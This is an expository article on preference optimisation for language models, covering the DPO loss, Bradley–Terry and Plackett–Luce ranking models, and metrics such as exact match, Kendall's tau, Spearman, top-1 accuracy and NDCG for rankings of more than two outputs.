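# Preference optimisation with rankings of more than two outputs

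## Preference pairs, the DPO loss and ranking accuracy

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Given a prompt $x$, the model defines a probability distribution over complete responses, called outputs and written $y$. A person or a program judges which of two or more outputs is better, and training shifts the distribution toward the better ones. Developers usually run this stage after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses.

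The best-known theory of the subject deals with two outputs at a time. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the DPO loss, which trains a model directly on pairs of outputs in which one was preferred to the other. But much preference data does not start out as pairs. Raters often rank four or more outputs, and automatic judges score whole batches. To use these longer rankings, researchers have to extend both the loss and the measure of whether a model has learned the order, and both extensions rely heavily on the pairwise version.

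### Pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two outputs, $(x, y_w, y_l)$, with $w$ for the winner and $l$ for the loser. For pairs judged by several raters, *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines $\alpha(x, y_1, y_2)$ as the share of raters who prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, and takes $y_w$ to be the majority's choice. Most datasets use a single rater or publish only the aggregate judgement, so $\alpha$ is usually unknown, and the pair doesn't show how large a majority preferred $y_w$.

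The Bradley–Terry model fills that gap with an assumption. Every output has a reward $r(x,y)$, a real number that nobody observes directly, and the probability that one output beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give each output an even chance. A lead of 1 gives the better output a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. The exponential of the reward is the output's strength, so an output's chance of winning is its share of the pair's total strength. Adding the same constant to both rewards changes nothing, and the derivation of DPO depends on exactly that.

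### From a reward to the DPO loss

Before DPO, the standard method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has two steps. Developers first fit a reward model to the pairs by maximum likelihood under Bradley–Terry. They then search for a policy, meaning the language model in training, that earns high reward without straying far from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the fine-tuned model from which training starts. The search maximises

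$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over outputs drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise, and the constant $\beta > 0$ sets how strongly the objective penalises departure from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on outputs similar to those in its training data, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

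This problem has an exact solution. Write out the KL term, divide by $-\beta$, and the task becomes to minimise the average of

$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y).$$

Now define a candidate distribution and the constant that makes it sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

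In terms of $\pi^*$, the quantity to minimise for each prompt is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions are identical, so the optimal policy is $\pi^*$. Its probability for each output is the reference model's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. The optimal policy stays close to the reference model when $\beta$ is large and moves further towards high-reward outputs as $\beta$ shrinks.

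Knowing the formula does not help much directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every text the model could produce. The trick in DPO is to run the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The first term on the right is the implicit reward, written $g(x,y)$ from here on. It measures how far the policy has raised or lowered an output's probability relative to the reference model. The troublesome term $\beta \log Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both outputs of a pair. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference of the two rewards, and in that difference the term cancels:

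$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(g(x,y_w) - g(x,y_l)\big).$$

The cancellation loses nothing of substance. Rafailov and colleagues prove that reward functions differing only by a function of the prompt imply the same preference probabilities and the same optimal policy. They also prove, under mild assumptions, that every family of such functions contains an implicit reward.

All that is left is to put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and maximise the likelihood of the observed pairs. The negative log-likelihood is the DPO loss:

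$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(g(x,y_w) - g(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where the average runs over the pairs in the dataset and $g$ is now the implicit reward of the policy in training: $\beta$ times the logarithm of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ divided by $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$.

The two-step procedure has become one classification problem, with no separate reward model and no need to sample from the policy during training.

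Write $p_w$ and $p_l$ for the policy's probabilities of the winner and the loser, and $q_w$ and $q_l$ for the reference model's. Chen and colleagues regroup the terms inside $\sigma$ so that the policy's probabilities stand together and the reference model's stand together:

$$\beta \log \frac{p_w}{p_l} + \beta \log \frac{q_l}{q_w}.$$

The logarithm in the second term is the reference log-ratio. It is positive when the reference model ranks the pair in the wrong order, and it stays fixed during training. At the first step the policy equals the reference model, so the two terms cancel and the loss on every pair is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$, whether or not the model ranks the pair correctly.

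The gradient makes the mechanism plainer. On a single pair, a step of gradient descent moves the parameters in the direction

$$\beta\, \sigma\big(g(x,y_l) - g(x,y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

The bracket pushes the winner's probability up and the loser's down. The factor in front is a weight, close to $\beta$ when the implicit rewards put the pair in the wrong order by a wide margin and close to zero when they put it in the right order by a similar margin. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weight can make the model degenerate. Because the weight depends on the implicit rewards, a pair has little effect on training once $g(x,y_w)$ is well above $g(x,y_l)$, even if the policy still gives the worse output the higher probability.

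The derivation assumes that the optimum $\pi^*$ can be chosen from all possible distributions, but a real network with a finite set of parameters cannot represent all of them. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) includes a toy case with three outputs whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. After DPO training, the policy gave them probabilities of 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32, so the best output was the least likely, and the average reward fell below its starting value. The failure depended on how often each pair appeared in the data. With ten comparisons of each of the three pairs, DPO kept the best output the most likely and raised the average reward. The example is tiny and built to fail, but it shows that, even for a list of three outputs, the mix of pairs can determine whether DPO raises or lowers the average reward.

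### Ranking accuracy and reward accuracy

Chen and colleagues use ranking accuracy to measure whether training taught the policy to favour the better output. For a single pair, it is 1 if the policy gives the better output at least as much probability as the worse one, $\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \ge \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$, and 0 otherwise. For a dataset, it is the average over the pairs. The definition doesn't involve the reference model.

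The probability of an output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments that a language model generates one at a time. Each additional token multiplies this product by a number below one, so long outputs tend to have tiny probabilities, and preferred outputs are usually longer. Chen and colleagues give an example from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogue data in which the preferred output is a long paragraph of advice on choosing a VPN service and the rejected output is "You're welcome." The reference log-ratio of this pair is 457.6 under their 2.8-billion-parameter reference model, so the short reply is $e^{457.6}$ times as probable as the long one.

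An obvious remedy is to replace each probability with its geometric mean per token. Chen and colleagues report this length-normalised accuracy alongside the plain one, but caution that nobody knows how to sample from length-normalised probabilities, so the corrected figure may mean little in practice. On the validation set of Alpaca Farm, where several people rated each pair, four preference-tuned models of about 7 billion parameters scored 40 to 42% with plain probabilities and 53 to 54% with normalised ones.

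Reward accuracy differs from ranking accuracy in that it compares implicit rewards instead of probabilities. It counts a pair as correct when $g(x,y_w) > g(x,y_l)$, and *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) counts a tie as one half. At the start of DPO training, every implicit reward is zero, so reward accuracy under this definition is exactly 50% on any dataset, while ranking accuracy is the same as the reference model's.

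Here is an invented pair on which the two measures disagree, with $\beta = 0.1$ and natural logarithms:

| | Better output | Worse output |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, reference model | −60 | −50 |
| Log-probability, policy after training | −56 | −53 |
| Implicit reward $g$ | 0.4 | −0.3 |

The better output has the higher implicit reward, so reward accuracy is 1. The loss on the pair has dropped from 0.693 to 0.403, which looks like success on a training curve. But ranking accuracy is still 0, because the policy gives the worse output a probability $e^3$, or about 20, times as high as the better one's. Training has reduced the gap in log-probability from 10 to 3. For this pair, the order flips only when the loss reaches 0.313, a threshold for which Chen and colleagues prove a general formula.

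A pair can also be ordered correctly by probability but wrongly by implicit reward. Suppose the reference model assigns log-probabilities of −50 to the better output and −60 to the worse, and training moves them to −52 and −58. The better output is still more probable, but the implicit rewards are −0.2 and 0.2, so reward accuracy is 0.

Disagreements like these are common in trained models. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, found that a model trained with DPO assigned the winner a higher average log-probability per token in only about half of its training pairs. They responded with a loss that uses no reference model and defines the reward as $\beta$ times that average log-probability, so the order by reward and the order by length-normalised probability agree by construction.

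Which measure to watch depends on what the model is for. Chen and colleagues argue that ranking accuracy matters more in practice, since users receive outputs sampled from $\pi_\theta$, not from the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. They add that it does not measure quality, since a model could become excellent at classifying preference pairs and still write badly. Reward accuracy is the natural choice when the trained model will be used to judge other texts. That use requires keeping the reference model, and the results can be modest. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of reward models across diverse preferences, the implicit reward of a DPO-trained 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model ordered 55.4% of pairs correctly, against 70.0% for a purpose-built reward model of similar size.

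### Where longer rankings come from

Human raters produced some of the earliest ranked lists used in language-model training. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI built InstructGPT with about 40 contractors. To speed up the work, OpenAI asked each contractor to rank between four and nine outputs to the same prompt. A ranking of $n$ outputs implies $n(n-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, so four outputs give 6 and nine give 36. Collecting 36 comparisons one pair at a time would mean presenting 72 texts instead of nine. The dataset covered 33,000 training prompts.

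The contractors who labelled the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Agreement on a whole ranking must be rarer, since two people who rank a list identically agree on every pair in it.

Ratings can also produce a ranking, though often one with ties. For *IndoPref* (2025), an Indonesian dataset, two groups of native speakers scored five model outputs per prompt for relevance and fluency, each on a 5-point scale. They also picked the output they liked best, but this pick alone does not rank the other four.

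Most large public datasets use a language model as the rater. The standard example is *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023). Cui and colleagues collected 63,967 prompts and, for each, drew four models at random from a pool of 17 to write one output each. GPT-4 then scored every output from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The average of these four scores is used to rank the outputs. Four outputs per prompt could give 383,802 pairs, but Cui and colleagues count 340,025, presumably because outputs with equal scores yield no pair.

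GPT-4 saw all four outputs at once so that it would apply one standard to them, and there is a little evidence that this helped. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on these joint scores and another on overall scores that GPT-4 gave to each output separately. On one test set of human preferences, the first model was right 65.2% of the time and the second 62.0%. However, the joint scores were also split into four aspects, which could explain the gap instead, and the two models were nearly level on the other three test sets.

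Recent work still uses this recipe. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reuses the UltraFeedback prompts, with outputs from 30 models, and takes the original dataset as a baseline. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe a family of open Swiss models. They used a judge model to score a large pool of outputs, built their DPO pairs from that pool, and released both the pool and the pairs.

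Developers can also sample a list of outputs from the model they are about to train, which keeps the data close to what that model would write anyway. In part of their work, Meng and colleagues did this by sampling five outputs per prompt, scoring them with an existing ranking model, keeping the best and worst as a pair, and discarding the other three. Five outputs contain ten pairs, so nine went unused. Experiments are needed to tell whether this wastes useful data or is a sensible filter.

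If a task has a checkable answer, a test can replace the reward model. A single pass-or-fail test splits a list of outputs into two groups but doesn't rank the outputs within each group. With several tests, one output can do better than another on the first test and worse on the second. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) treats the results as a partial order, which leaves some outputs unranked against each other, and trains on the total probability of all complete rankings consistent with that order.

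All these sources yield lists, so both the accuracy measure and the loss must be extended beyond pairs. Ranking accuracy for a pair depends on a single inequality between two probabilities. A list of four contains six such inequalities, so the measure needs a rule for scoring a policy that gets only five of them right. Bradley–Terry gives the probability that one output beats another but not the probability of a whole ordering, so DPO on lists needs a model of rankings. In their appendix, Rafailov and colleagues use the Plackett–Luce model, in which $Z(x)$ cancels just as it does for a pair. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes two other losses for lists from the same period, RRHF and PRO, neither of which uses a reference model.

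## Measuring ranking accuracy with more than two outputs

Suppose a policy ranks four outputs and gets five of the six pairs right. If the whole order must be correct, the ranking counts as wrong. If each pair is scored separately, it counts as five-sixths right. If only the top output matters, it counts as right as long as the one mistake is between the two worst outputs. All three rules are in use, and they give very different numbers for the same model.

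### Exact match

Chen and colleagues chose the strictest rule. Take a prompt with outputs $y_1, \dots, y_n$ and a given ranking $\rho$, in which $\rho_i$ is the place of output $y_i$ and 1 is the best place. Sorting the same outputs by the policy's probability gives a second ranking, $\nu$. The exact-match accuracy on the list is

$$\mathcal{R}_n(x, y_1, \dots, y_n) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \rho = \nu, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

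and the accuracy on a dataset is the average over its lists. With two outputs this is the pairwise measure again, except when the policy gives both exactly the same probability. The definition takes $\rho$ as given. If several people ranked the list, someone has to merge their rankings first, and Chen and colleagues call the best way of doing so an open question.

A policy gets the whole order right exactly when it gets every neighbouring pair right, since A above B and B above C imply A above C. A list of four outputs therefore needs three inequalities to hold.

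If a policy's ranking of $n$ outputs is unrelated to the given ranking, the two match with probability $1/n!$. This is 1/2 for a pair, 1/6 for three outputs, 1/24 (4.2%) for four and 1/120 (0.8%) for five. For nine outputs, the longest lists in the InstructGPT data, it is 1 in 362,880. On lists that long, nearly every model would score close to zero, so the scores of good and bad models would barely differ.

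### The scores on UltraFeedback

Chen and colleagues applied exact match to 1,000 randomly chosen UltraFeedback lists of four outputs. They tested 14 open models from 2019 to 2024, ranging from GPT-2 to Gemma 7B, so the results are now dated. The models reproduced GPT-4's order on 1.2 to 1.8% of the lists when they ranked outputs by raw probability, and on 2.1 to 3.5% when they used length-normalised probability. The same models scored under 60% on most of the pairwise datasets.

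The 3% on UltraFeedback is the share of whole lists ordered correctly, while the 55% is the share of pairs, so comparing them doesn't show that the models did far worse on UltraFeedback. Chance is 4.2% for whole lists and 50% for pairs, and a policy that orders pairs somewhat better than chance still gets few whole lists right. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for the same models on four-output UltraFeedback lists. A 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with ordinary DPO ordered 61.6% of pairs correctly and 8.8% of whole lists.

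Even so, the 2024 scores are below chance, and sampling noise explains only part of the gap. With 1,000 lists and a true rate of 4.2%, the standard error is about 0.6 percentage points. The best length-normalised score, 3.5%, is about one standard error below chance, while the best raw score, 1.8%, is nearly four below. The two explanations that follow, length and ties, are inferences from the published numbers.

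Length is the more likely cause for the raw scores. Raw probability strongly favours short outputs, so when the outputs differ a lot in length, sorting by it nearly amounts to sorting from shortest to longest. If the judge tends to prefer longer outputs, that order tends towards the reverse of the correct one.

The pairwise results are also below the 50% expected by chance. With raw probabilities, the models of Chen and colleagues scored about 46% on HH-RLHF, 39 to 42% on Alpaca Farm, and 23 to 25% on the test split of Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset of Reddit posts. Even a policy with a small bias against the correct order can score below chance on both measures. If each additional correctly ordered pair makes an order three-quarters as likely, the policy gets 40% of pairs right on lists of four, about the Alpaca Farm level, and matches the whole order 1.6% of the time, in the middle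 of the raw UltraFeedback range.

Length normalisation, written with logarithms, scores an output by

$$s(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $|y|$ is its number of tokens. The change raised accuracy for almost every model and dataset that Chen and colleagues tested. On the HH-RLHF test set, scores rose from about 46% to about 51%. On StackExchange Preferences, which they also scored by exact match, the range moved from 13–23% to 28–33%. (The number of answers varies from question to question there, so chance isn't a single $1/n!$.)

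On UltraFeedback, though, the normalised scores stayed below 4.2%. Either dividing by length doesn't remove all of length's influence, or another factor affected the scores.

Cui and colleagues count fewer pairs than four outputs per prompt could give. One possible reason is that GPT-4 gave some outputs equal scores. If ties explain the whole difference, there are 0.68 tied pairs per prompt on average.

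How this affects exact match depends on how the scoring code handles ties. If the code breaks ties arbitrarily, chance stays at 1/24, and only the best achievable score falls. If it gives tied outputs the same rank, a policy will almost never match the list, because it would have to give two different texts exactly the same probability. Up to 68% of lists would then count as failures regardless of the model, and chance could be as low as 1.3%. In that case, normalised scores of 2.1 to 3.5% might not be worse than guessing. The definition assumes a strict ranking, so it doesn't specify how tied lists were handled.

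More recent work can avoid ties and near-ties by filtering the dataset. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, scored five outputs per prompt with a reward model and found exact ties in 11.5% of the complete lists, because the reward model ran in low-precision arithmetic. They dropped those lists, along with any in which two neighbouring scores differed by less than 0.5, and kept 2,279 of 3,854. The remaining orders are clear, but also easier to recover than those in an unfiltered dataset.

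### Measures that give partial credit

The share of correct pairs applies the pairwise definition of accuracy to each pair in the list. A list of $n$ outputs has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, of which the policy orders $C$ correctly and $D$ wrongly. Without ties, the share is $C/(C+D)$, and a random order gets 1/2 on average for any list length.

Kendall's tau is the share of correct pairs minus the share of wrong ones:

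$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Kendall's tau runs from −1 for a reversed list to 1 for a perfectly ordered one, and averages 0 for random orders. Without ties, it equals twice the share of correctly ordered pairs, minus one, so reporting both adds no information.

Spearman's correlation works with places instead of pairs. If the policy puts output $i$ a distance of $d_i$ places from where it belongs, then, again without ties,

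$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Spearman's rho has the same range as Kendall's tau and also averages 0 for random orders. It squares each output's distance from its correct place, so one output that is three places off lowers rho more than three outputs that are each one place off.

Top-1 accuracy is 1 if the policy's highest-scoring output is the one ranked best, and 0 otherwise. It does not depend on how the policy orders the other outputs. A random ranking of $n$ outputs scores $1/n$ on average.

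Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG, comes from the evaluation of search engines, where the first few results matter most. Unlike the other measures, it needs a number for the quality of each output as well as an order. Zhao, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Ordinal Preference Optimization*, give the usual form. Let $\psi_j$ be the quality label of output $j$ and $t_j$ the place at which the model puts it. Then

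$$\mathrm{DCG} = \sum_{j} \frac{2^{\psi_j} - 1}{\log_2(t_j + 1)}, \qquad \mathrm{NDCG} = \frac{\mathrm{DCG}}{\mathrm{DCG}\text{ of the correct order}}.$$

The numerator is the gain from an output, and the denominator reduces that gain more for outputs further down the list. A cut-off version, NDCG@$k$, sums over only the top $k$ outputs. Zhao and colleagues also use a smoothed NDCG as a training loss.

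The examples below show how the measures score some orders when the correct order is A, B, C, D. For NDCG, outputs A, B, C and D have labels 4, 3, 2 and 1, respectively.

| Model's order | Exact match | Correct pairs | Kendall's tau | Spearman | Top-1 | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 1 | 6/6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, B, D, C | 0 | 5/6 | 0.67 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.99 |
| B, A, C, D | 0 | 5/6 | 0.67 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.86 |
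| C, B, A, D | 0 | 3/6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.72 |
| B, C, D, A | 0 | 3/6 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.74 |
| D, C, B, A | 0 | 0/6 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Average of all 24 orders | 0.04 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.78 |

The orders A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D each contain one swap of neighbours. Exact match gives both zero, the same as a complete reversal. The pair share, tau and Spearman give both the same high score. Only top-1 accuracy and NDCG score the second order lower for having the wrong winner, which is what matters if only the best output will be kept.

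The orders C, B, A, D and B, C, D, A have three wrong pairs each. Spearman correlation is higher for the first, because the second moves the best output three places. NDCG is slightly higher for the second, because it has the second-best output on top.

NDCG can make a model look better than it is. In this example, a random order averages 0.78, and even the reversed list gets 0.60. The random baseline also depends on the scale of the labels. Dividing the same four labels by five, so that they lie between 0 and 1, raises the average for a random order to 0.86.

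An NDCG score is hard to interpret without the score of a random order for comparison. In one test of their method, Wu and colleagues put the entire weight of the training loss on the worst possible ranking of each list. The resulting model was right about the top output 23.7% of the time and about the full order 4.0% of the time, close to the chance levels of 25% and 4.2%. Its NDCG was still 0.794, only 0.08 below the 0.874 reached by the best setting in the same test.

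The share of correct pairs can also overstate how well a model judges quality. In data from Haldar and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model ordered 67.9% of pairs correctly in lists of five before preference training, but it identified the best output only 29.3% of the time, against a chance level of 20%, and matched the full order 3.0% of the time.

The way Haldar and colleagues built the lists suggests why. One of the five outputs always came from a much weaker model, and before filtering it ranked last in 80% of lists. A policy that could spot only the worst output would get the four pairs containing that output right and half of the other six, for a pair accuracy of 70%. It would find the best output 25% of the time and the full order 4.2% of the time. All three numbers are close to the observed ones. The real model may do something subtler, but it could reach its pair accuracy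 of 67.9% without being able to tell the four better outputs apart. One obviously bad output raises pair accuracy, tau and Spearman together, though by less in a longer list.

### What recent work reports, and what it ranks by

These measures all compare a given ranking with a ranking by some score, which can be either the policy's probability or its implicit reward. The two scores can order the same outputs differently, even when there are only two. Length affects the implicit reward less, because the log-probabilities under the policy and the reference model both fall as a text gets longer, and subtracting one from the other removes much of this shared trend.

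Haldar and colleagues rank outputs by length-normalised log-probability. Their main measures are Spearman's correlation and top-1 accuracy. They also report Kendall's tau, pair accuracy, exact match and the average number of places by which an output is misplaced, which is expected to be 1.6 for five outputs in random order. Zhao and colleagues compute NDCG on implicit rewards.

Wu and colleagues use Kendall's tau as their main measure on fixed lists, and also report top-1 accuracy, exact match, NDCG and pair accuracy. They describe the ranking score as a scalar that each method assigns to the outputs, which could mean either an implicit reward or a probability. In a second set of experiments, where the model generates its own lists during training, the smaller supervised fine-tuned model serves as the reference and gets 58.6% of pairs right. Its implicit rewards measured against itself would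 all be zero and could not rank anything, so the ranking in those experiments probably uses probabilities.

Top-1 accuracy has become the standard metric in benchmarks for reward models. The scores in these tests come from a separate reward model or a language model acting as judge, not from a policy's probabilities. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) collected 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of the domains, each prompt has one correct output and three wrong ones, and a reward model passes if it gives the correct one the highest score. The three wrong outputs aren't ranked against each other, so neither tau nor exact match would make sense. Three of the eight earlier test sets the paper compares also use more than two outputs per prompt.

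The sixth domain covers questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model has to score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and it earns further credit if the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers.

Malik and colleagues say they used four outputs partly because guessing then yields 25% instead of 50%, which leaves more room between weak and strong models. Their best model averaged 84.1% over the six domains but only 66.3% on precise instruction-following. Leading models scored 20 or more points lower than on the original RewardBench, which uses pairs. The prompts are harder, but the format could explain much of the drop. A reward model that beats any single wrong answer 90% of the time would beat all three only 73% of the time if its errors were independent.

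Language-model judges can take the same test either by picking the best of the four outputs or by rating each one separately. Malik and colleagues report whichever method works better for each judge. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses only picking, with the four outputs in shuffled order, and leaves out the domain with several correct answers because a judge picks just one output.

Some evidence suggests that top-1 accuracy predicts how useful a reward model is for selecting one output. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to select the best of 16 outputs on seven other benchmarks. The quality of the selected outputs correlated at 0.87 with the models' RewardBench 2 scores. The relationship was much weaker when they used 17 reward models to train a policy by reinforcement learning. Reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, and some of the top scorers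 did badly because they were built on a different base model from the policy's.

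## The Plackett–Luce loss for a full ranking

Researchers usually extend DPO from pairs to full rankings by replacing the Bradley–Terry model with the Plackett–Luce model. This model combines an assumption that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959 with a 1975 derivation by the statistician Robin Plackett. *Follow the Winners* (2026) traces its use in machine learning to learning-to-rank, the field that trains systems to order items such as search results, where researchers were fitting scoring functions to rankings by maximum likelihood before DPO appeared.

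### A ranking as a sequence of choices

The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as if the rater built it from the top. The rater picks the best output from the whole list, then the best of those left, and continues until one remains. At each stage, an output's chance of being the pick is its share of the remaining strength, where strength is the exponential of the reward. Number the outputs so that $y_1$ is the best and $y_n$ the worst. The probability of the order is then

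$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_n \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} \frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{n} e^{r(x,y_j)}}.$$

The last factor is always 1, because only one output is left, so a list of $n$ outputs involves $n-1$ real choices.

*Modelling rankings in R* (Turner, van Etten and colleagues, 2018) derives this formula from Luce's choice axiom, which states that the odds of choosing one item over another do not depend on what else is available. As an assumption about raters, this looks doubtful when a list contains near-duplicates. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), critics often call the axiom too restrictive, but it remains popular because it keeps the mathematics tractable.

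Take three outputs, A, B and C, with strengths 4, 2 and 1. A wins the first choice with probability 4/7. B then beats C with probability 2/3, so the order A, B, C has probability 8/21, or 0.381. The other five orders work the same way:

| Order | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4/7 × 2/3 | 0.381 |
| B, A, C | 2/7 × 4/5 | 0.229 |
| A, C, B | 4/7 × 1/3 | 0.190 |
| C, A, B | 1/7 × 4/6 | 0.095 |
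| B, C, A | 2/7 × 1/5 | 0.057 |
| C, B, A | 1/7 × 2/6 | 0.048 |

The most probable order always ranks the outputs from strongest to weakest, as *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017) notes. Here even that order has a probability below one half. The least probable order is the reverse.

Wu and colleagues explain both facts with a short argument. Every order has the same numerator, the product of the strengths (here 4 × 2 × 1 = 8), so only the denominators differ. Swapping two neighbours changes just one denominator. For A, B, C the denominators are 7 and 3, and for B, A, C they are 7 and 5. Placing the stronger neighbour first leaves less total strength among the remaining outputs, which makes the next denominator smaller and the order more probable. Wu and colleagues use this in their training method, which requires the ranking with the highest loss for each list. They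 find it by sorting the outputs from weakest to strongest instead of checking all $n!$ orders.

The direction of the choices matters, because picking the worst output first, then the worst of the rest, would generally give the rankings different probabilities.

### Pairs inside a list

In the example, A comes above B in three of the six orders. Their probabilities are 0.381, 0.190 and 0.095, which add up to 2/3. The Bradley–Terry model gives the same probability of A ranking above B from their strengths of 4 and 2 alone, so including C in the list doesn't change it.

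The same holds for any two outputs in any list. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* includes a neat proof. Give each output an independent random waiting time from an exponential distribution whose rate is the output's strength, so that strong outputs tend to arrive early. Exponential waiting times have two convenient properties:

- The probability that a particular output arrives first is its share of the total strength.
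- However long the wait has been so far, the remaining waits follow the same distributions as at the start.

The first arrival therefore follows the Plackett–Luce rule for the first choice. After it, the wait for the other outputs starts afresh, so the next arrival follows the rule for the second choice, and so on down the list. The order of arrival is a Plackett–Luce ranking. But whether output $i$ arrives before output $j$ depends only on their own two waiting times. With strengths $v_i$ and $v_j$, the probability is

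$$P(y_i \succ y_j \mid x) = \frac{v_i}{v_i + v_j},$$

whatever else the list contains.

This argument also covers larger subsets. If we delete some outputs from a Plackett–Luce ranking, the order of the rest still follows a Plackett–Luce model with the same strengths. A single reward function can therefore account for a dataset that mixes pairs, triples and longer lists. A policy trained on lists also gives the probability that $y_i$ is preferred to $y_j$ as $\sigma(g(x,y_i) - g(x,y_j))$, just as a policy trained on pairs does.

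Under the Plackett–Luce model, the likelihood of a ranking is not the product of the likelihoods of its pairs, because the pairwise outcomes are not independent. Suppose A ranks above B with probability 2/3, A above C with probability 4/5, and B above C with probability 2/3. The product of these is 0.356, but the order A, B, C has probability 0.381.

### From the model to the loss

Rafailov and colleagues derive the list form of DPO with the same substitution as for pairs. The reward equals the implicit reward plus a term that depends only on the prompt, $r(x,y) = g(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Taking exponentials turns the added term into a factor: $e^{r(x,y)} = Z(x)^{\beta} e^{g(x,y)}$. The probability of the $k$-th choice becomes

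$$\frac{Z(x)^{\beta}\, e^{g(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{n} Z(x)^{\beta}\, e^{g(x,y_j)}} = \frac{e^{g(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{n} e^{g(x,y_j)}}.$$

The denominator loses a term at every stage, but $Z(x)^{\beta}$ multiplies the numerator and every remaining term, so it cancels at each stage. This again removes the sum over all possible texts, leaving an expression that involves only the $n$ outputs in the list.

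Write $g_k$ for $g(x,y_k)$. The negative log-likelihood of the ranking is the list DPO loss, averaged over the lists in the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \log \frac{e^{g_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{n} e^{g_j}}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j=k+1}^{n} e^{g_j - g_k}\Big)\right].$$

With $n = 2$ there is one choice, and the loss is $\log(1 + e^{g_2 - g_1}) = -\log \sigma(g_1 - g_2)$, which is the ordinary DPO loss.

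If the policy's implicit rewards give A, B and C the strengths 4, 2 and 1, and the data rank them A, B, C, the first choice contributes $-\log(4/7) = 0.560$ to the loss and the second contributes $-\log(2/3) = 0.405$, for a total of 0.965. If the data ranked them C, B, A instead, the loss would be $\log 21 = 3.045$.

Those strengths correspond to large changes in probability. An output's strength is $(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})^{\beta}$, so with $\beta = 0.1$, A has twice the strength of B only if training has multiplied the ratio of A's probability to B's by $2^{10}$, or 1,024.

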